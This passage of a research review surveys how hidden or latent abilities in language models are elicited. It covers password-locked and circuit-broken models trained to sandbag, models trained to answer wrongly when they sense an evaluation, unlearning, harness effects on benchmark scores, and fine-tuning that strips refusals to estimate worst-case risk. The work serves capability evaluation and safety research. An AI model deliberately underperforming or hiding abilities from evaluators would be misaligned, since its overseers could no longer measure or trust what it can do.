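The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the original weights, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Many layers share the same trained numbers, so there can be as few as one trained number in total.

Training 13 numbers brought the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Instruct to about 91% on GSM8K. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper lists the untrained model's score as both 76% and 88.2%. The higher figure comes from an earlier study, which may have tested the model differently. Harder problems left more room to improve. The same training raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the way to the 55.2% that full training achieved. Here too, the untrained and fully trained scores come from the earlier study.

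At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. That is too little to contain the skill, as in the earlier experiments with ten or a hundred randomly chosen weights, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. Some of it may have come from post-training rather than pretraining, because Qwen2.5-Instruct had been through both.

Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that to imitate an example, a model must absorb many details of wording that are irrelevant to getting the answer right. A reward contains at most one bit per answer, and over many samples only the features that affect success matter. They think the 13 numbers may mainly change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer.

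### Familiar problems

A small adaptation could also raise a model's score by helping it recall problems it has already seen. If the pretraining data included GSM8K or MATH500 problems, the adaptation would still bring out something in the weights, but it would be memorized solutions rather than a general ability to reason. Memorized solutions would also help a base model in tests that allow hundreds of tries at each problem.

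The concern is greatest for Qwen models, which most of these studies use. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. They say this may fit reports that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining, but they also mention differences in architecture and training. A model can also respond better to small updates simply because it has learned more mathematics.

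Scores can rise even when the training signal contains no information about which answers are correct. In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors, which they call steering vectors, using the test questions but not the answers. They trained it to make the model more certain of each next token. This raised the average score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math on four mathematics benchmarks from 30.8% to 48.0%. The average for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 rose only from 26.1% to 26.6%.

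The 20 vectors can hold far more information than 13 numbers, but the training provided no solutions for them to store, so they must have brought out something the Qwen model already had, whether skill or memory. Vectors trained on MATH500 also raised the model's score on AMC from 42.5% to 62.5%, which suggests that they did more than help it recall particular test problems. This evidence is weaker if the model had already seen both benchmarks.

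Part of the gain may just reflect a low baseline score. Kang and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen model scored 51.0% on MATH500, while Morris and colleagues list 63.6% for what appears to be the same model. That 12.6-point difference is more than half of the 23-point improvement the vectors produced on that benchmark. The comparison with Llama is also uneven, because Kang and colleagues trained Llama's vectors with a learning rate 200 times lower after a higher one failed.

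Using newer problems and other model families partly protects against contamination. On AIME 2025, which appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model had an especially large advantage when they required sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a Llama base model also caught up with its trained version. In Zhang and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-weight Llama model's score on MATH500 from 46.2% to 59.3%, and replacing a few of the base model's tokens raised its score to 57.5%. Qwen's memorisation of benchmarks cannot explain these Llama results, though Llama's own pretraining data may include some of the problems.

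### Why larger models need less

In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model with 32 billion weights reasoned substantially better after training. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of new solutions. The smaller models seem to have learned what such solutions look like without being able to carry out the steps reliably.

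The larger model also improved substantially with a rank-1 LoRA update that trained 0.03% as many numbers (roughly 10 million, if the percentage is of all 32 billion weights), so it did not need more trained numbers to benefit. The natural explanation is that it already had more of the necessary skills, and training on the 29 solutions only combined them.

But larger models may also learn new things from fewer examples. If so, the 32-billion-weight model could have learned a new technique from solutions that were too few for the smaller ones. The results of Morris and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the performance of full training. Learning from fewer examples doesn't let 13 numbers hold more than 208 bits, so the larger model must supply more of the ability itself.

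Even so, a successful adaptation with few trained numbers may have taught the model something, because a useful rule can be very short. If a model never checked its answers by substituting them into the original equation, a 208-bit update could in principle add that check and improve its results on thousands of problems. The model would already be able to substitute and calculate, but the update would have supplied the missing rule. The score would be the same if the model already made this check sometimes and the update only made it more frequent.

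## Tests on models whose hidden or missing abilities are known

A model that withholds correct answers can get the same test score as one that never learned them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building models whose abilities they know. They can keep the relevant text out of a model's pretraining data, suppress an ability the model has already learned, or train the model to hide one. They then measure what it takes to make each model perform the task.

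### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They count a model as having an ability if it shows the ability in response to some prompt that doesn't supply it. The ability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know such a prompt.

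The researchers locked a model by fine-tuning it on two sets of examples. In one set, the prompts contained the password and the answers came from a strong model. In the other, the prompts contained a wrong password or none, and the answers came from a much weaker model. One model with 7 billion weights learned to program like a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

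In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One answer cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must already have been in the weights. Recovering performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter is less informative than a full written answer and easier to memorise. The right choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, while a 300-token solution carries about 300 bits at the earlier estimate of one bit per token.

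Training on one subject also restored others. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, examples from one improved performance on the other, and examples from one branch of mathematics fully restored performance on the rest. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject. Unlocking carried over even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were lower quality. This transfer is stronger evidence of elicitation than fast recovery alone, because solutions to mathematics problems contain very little information about how to write programs.

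Elicitation was less successful when the examples were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models' scores above Llama's own, but often left them far below their scores with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Good examples can also fail if the model cannot imitate them well. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a program, training on reference explanations left a large gap from the score with the password, while training on explanations from the strong model used in the locking nearly closed it.

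Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it produced too few correct solutions to reward. When they replaced the weak model with one that produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability. The ability was in the weights in every case, so the failure of reinforcement learning is not good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

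### Stronger locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions and programming. To make password-locked models harder to unlock, the researchers added circuit-breaking, which trains a model to change its internal vectors as well as its output when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering vectors could not, and only fine-tuning worked in programming.

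In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried a range of methods on both kinds of test model. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for models built from two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. Results for methods that change the weights are averages over five runs.

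| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that begins the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Prompt with five examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
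| Trained changes to selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method did best on all four models. The circuit-broken base model scored 60.8% with one prompt and 26.8% with another. The same kind of prompt can have opposite effects on different models. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to answer wrongly. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the MMLU score of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 27.3% to 73.0%, but lowered that of a 24-billion-weight Mistral model from 24.3% to 15.6%.

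Some of the scores in the table are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Hofstätter and colleagues' models learned to give wrong answers when the password was missing. Unless many of its answers are unusable, a model that reliably does worse than guessing must have some information about which answers are right, so such a score is a sign of a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models don't show this sign, because they imitate a merely weak model.

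The low scores for fine-tuning on password-locked models seem to conflict with the results of Le and colleagues, who fine-tuned eleven such models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between a model's score without the password and its score with it. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used small sets of examples, as few as four in some tests, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over the five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model.

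Le and colleagues also showed that the earlier failure of steering depended on the type of steering. Their method, a different fixed edit to the model's internal vectors, recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the same eleven models. On Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models, it recovered 99% and 94% for the two versions of Mistral but only 44% for a Gemma model. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to fit the edit, far too few to supply the answers to new questions. An edit fitted on school science questions also worked on other subjects. The lock therefore seems to control whether the model withholds answers, whatever the subject. This could explain why unlocking carried over between subjects in Greenblatt and colleagues' tests.

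Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model whose accuracy, with the password, was within 4 percentage points of the original model's. The ability was still there, but every small adaptation they tried largely failed to bring it out. The edit lowered performance slightly, a trained soft prompt recovered at most 2% of the gap, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The result also depends on how researchers score the answers. When Le and colleagues looked only at which option Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model preferred, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35%.

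### Suppressed abilities

Fine-tuning can make an ability disappear from a model's behaviour even when nobody intends this. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether such training deletes the ability or only hides it. They trained a small transformer to count the letters a, b and c in strings, then fine-tuned it to count only b. Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a, so for those strings the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

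When the model had rarely counted b's in pretraining, it learned this shortcut and stopped reporting the number of a's correctly. But a linear probe could still read that number from its internal vectors, and removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a's again. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a wrapper. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data changed the underlying computation more. Their experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact under a wrapper, but not that it always does.

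They also retrained the models to count a and measured how many steps this took. Models trained extensively on counting b during pretraining recovered the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little such training took about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b but not a took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues then tested small language models that wrote simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists and compared them with a control that had seen no twists in pretraining. In the fairest comparison, both models initially included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share was 56% for the model trained to stop writing twists and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control was slightly ahead, at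 81% to 75%.

All but one of the percentages in this experiment match multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The standard error would then be up to 12 percentage points, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence. The training losses are more convincing, because the suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

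Knowledge can also survive unlearning, the term for methods designed to remove it from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model after it had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. When the researchers supplied the first words of a sentence that would give an author's name, the model usually completed it correctly. The names were invented, so the model could not have known them from ordinary text. The unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the names largely intact.

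An ability may also be only partly intact. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that, in a very small artificial network, training on other outputs weakened the internal signal for a suppressed output, but stronger probes could still detect some information about it. The paper warns that language models may not behave the same way.

### Abilities that a model never learned

Researchers can study missing abilities by controlling a model's pretraining data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed documents about a sensitive area of biology from some models' training data. They then compared these models with others that had been trained on the documents before circuit-breaking was used to suppress the knowledge.

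Raising scores on this subject took far more further training in the filtered models than in the suppressed ones. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier methods of suppression, while the filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, counting repeats. The difference was even clearer with unrelated text, which brought back the suppressed knowledge but did nothing for the filtered models. Unrelated text could not have supplied the missing facts, so the knowledge must have remained in the suppressed models' weights.

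The filtered models could still use such facts when a passage in the prompt contained them, so they lacked only the content.

Even 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of these models' pretraining data. If the filtered models had learned the subject after training on twice as many tokens, Harding and Sharadin's comparison with the original training could still have counted it as an ability they already had. The amount of further training relative to pretraining is therefore a poor guide to whether an ability is new, unless there is also a model known to lack that ability for comparison.

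A higher test score doesn't always mean that the model has gained or recovered the knowledge. On the original biology test, choosing the longest option was right 46% of the time, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Training filtered models on deliberately incorrect documents still often raised their scores. False documents should not teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

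### Relearning speed as a test of presence

If suppressed abilities return quickly and missing ones take much longer to learn, the speed of learning could show whether an ability was already present. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind to check how much a model retains after unlearning. The table compares how much training was needed in the experiments above.

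| Test model | State of the ability | Training needed | Control without the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, long answers | Hidden | Often 1 example | Not tested |
| Password-locked, multiple choice | Hidden | A few hundred examples | Not tested |
| Counting model, much practice at b | Suppressed | 100 to 1,000 steps | 4,500 steps |
| Counting model, little practice at b | Suppressed | 3,000 steps | 4,500 steps |
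| Language models with earlier suppression methods | Suppressed | Several hundred steps or fewer | Not a matched test |
| Language models with filtered pretraining data | Never learned | More than 10,000 steps | Does not apply |

The figures follow the expected order only roughly, and they come from different tasks, models and training procedures. A fairer measure divides the control's training time by that of the test model:

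$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{N_{\text{control}}}{N_{\text{test}}}$$

For the counting models, the speed-up is between 4.5 and 45 with much practice but only 1.5 with little practice. However, the probe and the removal of neurons showed that the ability had survived even in the models with little practice. An ability can therefore be intact even when the speed-up is small, especially if the control had an advantage such as a higher learning rate.

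A model can also learn an ability it lacked quickly if the task is easy. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with networks that learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then lost some rules during fine-tuning. Networks with random weights learned the lowest-level rules in very few steps. The fine-tuned networks took longer to relearn them because they first had to undo the suppression. At the higher levels, relearning was much faster than learning from scratch, but this advantage disappeared if the earlier fine-tuning had gone on long enough. Relearning had already begun to slow down while a probe could still read the relevant information almost perfectly, so lost information wasn't the only cause.

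The time a model takes to learn a subject reflects both missing knowledge and any earlier training that made the subject harder to learn, so slow learning does not prove that the knowledge was merely missing. *DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data and also trained models during pretraining not to learn medicine. Medicine was then substantially harder to teach to these models than to models that had only had the documents removed.

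Even when a model does relearn an ability faster, it may have kept only part of what the ability requires. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, like children adopted into a different country. Models that had once learned German relearned it faster than models that had started with English learned it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on German. These layers process sounds before the network identifies the units that distinguish words. The models had therefore probably kept features useful for processing German speech, and the later training still had to restore much of the language.

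*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. This definition does not depend on relearning speed, so knowledge that returns only after a few steps of fine-tuning counts as erased, although Jain and colleagues would take its quick return as evidence that it was still there. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge it classifies as erased.

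The content of the training data is often a better guide than the speed of learning to whether a model already had an ability. If a model recovers knowledge that the data could not have supplied, the knowledge was probably in its weights, provided that the score doesn't come from test-taking tricks. So the return of programming ability after training on mathematics, and of biology knowledge after training on unrelated text, is stronger evidence than a low number of training steps. Donoway and colleagues used known abilities in a similar way to check EDL, a measure of added information. They taught a model a skill before measuring EDL.

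### Artificial locks and natural latent abilities

A password lock may be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ability from showing in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to give strong answers when they saw the password, so that behaviour was recent and well practised. The models needed only a simple rule to choose between strong and weak answers. In two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised the score. Those answers were no better than the locked model's, so the training must have weakened the lock.

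To test whether adding the lock after pretraining mattered, they trained small transformers to apply sequences of 32 simple functions to four digits. Without the password, the models were supposed to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of the functions. Some models learned all the functions first and the lock later, while others learned both together from the start. The models that learned both together needed two to four times as much data to unlock. This difference is much smaller than the one between suppressed and filtered language models, and the total number of examples was still small.

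In other respects, a natural latent ability may be easier to bring out than one hidden by training. Reynolds and McDonell got better translations from GPT-3 by changing the format of the prompt, but no earlier training had taught the model to translate badly. A locked model has been trained to perform poorly on exactly the questions the evaluator asks, and circuit-breaking makes this harder to reverse.

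To get closer to natural cases, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. These models had no fixed password, and the researchers tested them with cues that were not used in training. The fixed edit still recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in models from three families when the answer was a single choice. When the models instead learned to write out wrong answers at length, there were four usable training runs, and in three of them no edit recovered the ability without damaging the text.

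An edit fitted to one kind of hiding usually failed on another. Edits from models that had followed a prompt to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing in password-locked models, and edits from password-locked models worked only partly and unreliably on the prompted ones. Because both kinds of hiding were artificial and concealed the same ability, this poor transfer suggests that the results may not carry over to unintentional hiding, which Le and colleagues have not tested. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise consider their own results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance.

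Many natural latent abilities may also be less complete than the ones researchers lock. A password-locked model has been trained on the whole task, whereas the model with the French invoice could translate and add but seldom did both in one go. One good example might be enough to get such a model to combine the two skills, or training might first have to build a connection between them. Experiments with password locks cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the locked ability already works from start to finish.

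## How far the upper limit of a fixed model can be known

An evaluator can get a reference score for a password-locked model by entering the password, but has no such score for an ordinary model. If the evaluator's best prompt, tools and fine-tuning bring an ordinary model to 60%, someone else might still reach 90% with the same weights.

Let $s(a)$ be the model's score with adaptation $a$, and let $A_B$ be all the adaptations that someone with budget $B$ could find. The upper limit for that budget is $U(B)$. An evaluator tries only some of these adaptations, the set $T$, so

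$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\le\; U(B) = \max_{a \in A_B} s(a)$$

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and its upper limit. Apart from luck and scoring errors, a success proves that the limit is at least that high, while a failure rules out only the adaptation that was tried. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. With new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several.

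### From a best effort to an upper limit

Several assumptions must hold before an evaluator can conclude from their own best score that nobody with the same model and budget will score much higher. The model must have performed as well as it could in the tests, and the evaluator must have searched for ways to raise the score at least as well as anyone else would. Methods must not improve, and prices must not fall, during the period the claim covers. The test must also represent the real task, since, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a score of 60% on a set of questions predicts performance only on similar questions.

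Behaviour alone cannot show that a model is doing its best. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves this for simplified agents whose replies depend only on which inputs they can tell apart. Such an agent must treat two inputs alike if it cannot distinguish them, but it can also treat them alike when it can. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the agent is unable to draw a distinction, although a pass can prove that it does. No behavioural test could tell a weak model from a strong one that imitated it exactly. Fine-tuning can get around this limit because it changes the weights, which in Mahran's terms produces a different agent. It unlocked many password-locked models but largely failed on a circuit-broken one.

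The quality of the search is easier to judge. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests comparing the red team, the people who try to make the model do something dangerous, with the adversaries it represents, in both labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but no red team can match the entire machine learning research community.

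A simple calculation shows how much the number of later attempts matters. Suppose $n$ teams have tried to raise a model's score and $m$ equally skilled teams will try later with the same methods. Each team is equally likely to get the best score, so the probability that a later team beats all the earlier ones is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

After ten attempts, the next team has only a 9% chance of setting a record, but if 1,000 more teams try, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The new record may be only slightly higher, so we can't infer the size of the elicitation gap from these probabilities.

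As elicitation methods improve, later tests are more likely to beat a model's highest score so far, perhaps by a lot. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as methods improve, which works as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and can still respond to the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools at least every six months.

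### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The elicitation gap can still be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for one model with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue.

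| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098), so a larger budget does not explain the difference. An evaluator with only the standard harness could have tried all six settings and still underestimated the limit by 37 points.

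OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to interpret the game afresh on every move. Retaining its reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

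By most of the criteria defined earlier, the better harness elicits ability more than it supplies it. The settings are easy to change and contain nothing about any particular game, so the ability was reachable with very little added information. The model works out the rules and plans the moves using its own weights. The harness supplies memory, but the model produces the contents, as with the written translation of the French invoice. The sampling criterion is less helpful, because one score per setting doesn't show how often the model would succeed over hundreds of tries in the standard harness.

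OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so testing Astra without it may understate what the model can do. But ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and 62.7% is a valid result for that purpose. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison, which TNW also made, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

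Tools make it harder to separate the model's ability from outside help. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. The ability to write these programs came from the weights, while the interpreter ran the long, exact searches. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Mahran allows the agent under test to be either the bare model or the whole deployed system. Someone evaluating misuse risk should choose the whole system, since an attacker would have the tools too.

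Outsiders may also find a better harness than the developer's or the benchmark's. Strands Agents reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's comparison.

### Searching systematically

Some published guidance tries to make the search less dependent on luck. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed estimating what a model could do after moderate further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, then improves it on a set of development tasks and measures it on separate test tasks. METR divides the remaining failures into three groups:

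- Spurious failures, such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Evaluators should fix them even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development tasks but leave any that remain in the final test.
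- Trade-offs have a fix that may cause problems elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens.

METR's classification of failures as spurious or real partly follows the distinction between elicitation and teaching, but for missing facts it depends on how widely the fix applies. A failure is spurious if one line in every prompt would supply the missing fact, such as today's date, and real if the fact matters only to a particular task. Adding the date teaches the model something, but it doesn't give the model the solution to any task.

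At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to find one. METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model and adding a safety margin for future improvements. It describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

To estimate how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured how much successive improvements helped GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and other work with tools. OpenAI's post-training raised the model's success rate from about 5% to 30%. METR's better prompts, extra tools and a trained model that chose among eight possible actions raised it only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model already competently trained for such work.

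Given Astra's 37-point gain, a margin based on those eight points could be far too small. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different and METR's guidance already called for a way to manage long tasks. METR also lacked full access to GPT-4's weights, so it could not try every kind of fine-tuning.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute advises researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, and report negative results so that others don't repeat them. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It also matches its elicitation effort to the actor under consideration, since a novice and a well-funded group differ in skill, subject knowledge and access to compute.

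Specifying the actor makes the budget $B$ concrete but does not determine how hard to search. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort of a motivated bad actor, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can also act as the adversary and train the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did before it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to remove refusals and improve the larger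 gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly from removing refusals and adding a web browser. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so at least part of the later rise was elicitation. Browsing could also supply facts that the weights lacked, so a higher score with a browser is weaker evidence of latent knowledge. The adapted model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

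In cybersecurity, training gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges produced a small gain, within the margin of error. Three other approaches, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not have helped. Many of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that it would need about 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live, monitored system would be much riskier.

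OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes from these tests that the model did not reach the company's High capability level in either field, even with robust fine-tuning. This is much better evidence of an upper limit than a test of the released model, because few attackers could match OpenAI's methods and budget. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the limit because their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

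### What developers disclose

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe some similar precautions. In July 2026, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 because the released model refused to help with influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was still well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version, for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, it automatically reviewed the model's reasoning for deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading.

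These checks mainly address whether the model performed at its best. They are less informative about whether another team could find better tools or training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does take tools into account, rating Astra's cyber capability as Critical because "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

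*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation methods is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers present their results as lower bounds and publish the test conditions. Others could then see, for instance, whether a low score came from one prompt or weeks of fine-tuning.

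### When anyone can change the weights

Releasing a model's weights makes an underestimate of its abilities harder to correct. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it, and Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore calls for elicitation tests before weights are released.

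If a dangerous ability doesn't appear in tests, the model is safer if the ability is missing than if it is latent. A few examples may be enough to unlock a latent ability, as with many password-locked models, and the adaptation may fit in a kilobyte that anyone could copy. If the ability is missing, someone has to supply the content, and the models with filtered pretraining data resisted relearning through 300 million tokens of relevant text.

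When a model lacks certain facts, there is a real upper limit on how many of them a prompt of a given length can supply. If the weights contain no information about a list of random ten-digit catalogue numbers, even the best 20-token instruction, which carries at most 312 bits, can supply only about nine of them. But an evaluator has to know that the facts are missing, which usually requires control over the pretraining data. An attacker can also raise the limit by using a longer prompt or a web search. Skills have no comparable list of missing items, because a model may be able to build a new skill from parts it already has.

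Critics can reply that the distinction between eliciting and teaching matters less as teaching requires less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, 300 million tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or roughly nine hours on one processor that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ per second. Even a hundred times as much training would take only about five weeks. Only one person or group has to do the training, since others can download the resulting adapter.

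A lack of training data may be a more lasting barrier than a lack of computation, but stronger models can now write much of that data. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models trained on a stronger model's outputs recovered roughly 25% to 39% of the performance gap on one measure of a hazardous skill. The title describes this as elicitation, but training on a stronger model's outputs can also teach a model new abilities.

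These arguments are strongest for facts and narrow skills that a stronger model can already demonstrate. Wallace and colleagues had a large budget, expert help and practice material made with a stronger model, but they barely improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity. The main obstacle was the model's general weakness at long tasks, which a few hundred more practice problems did not fix.
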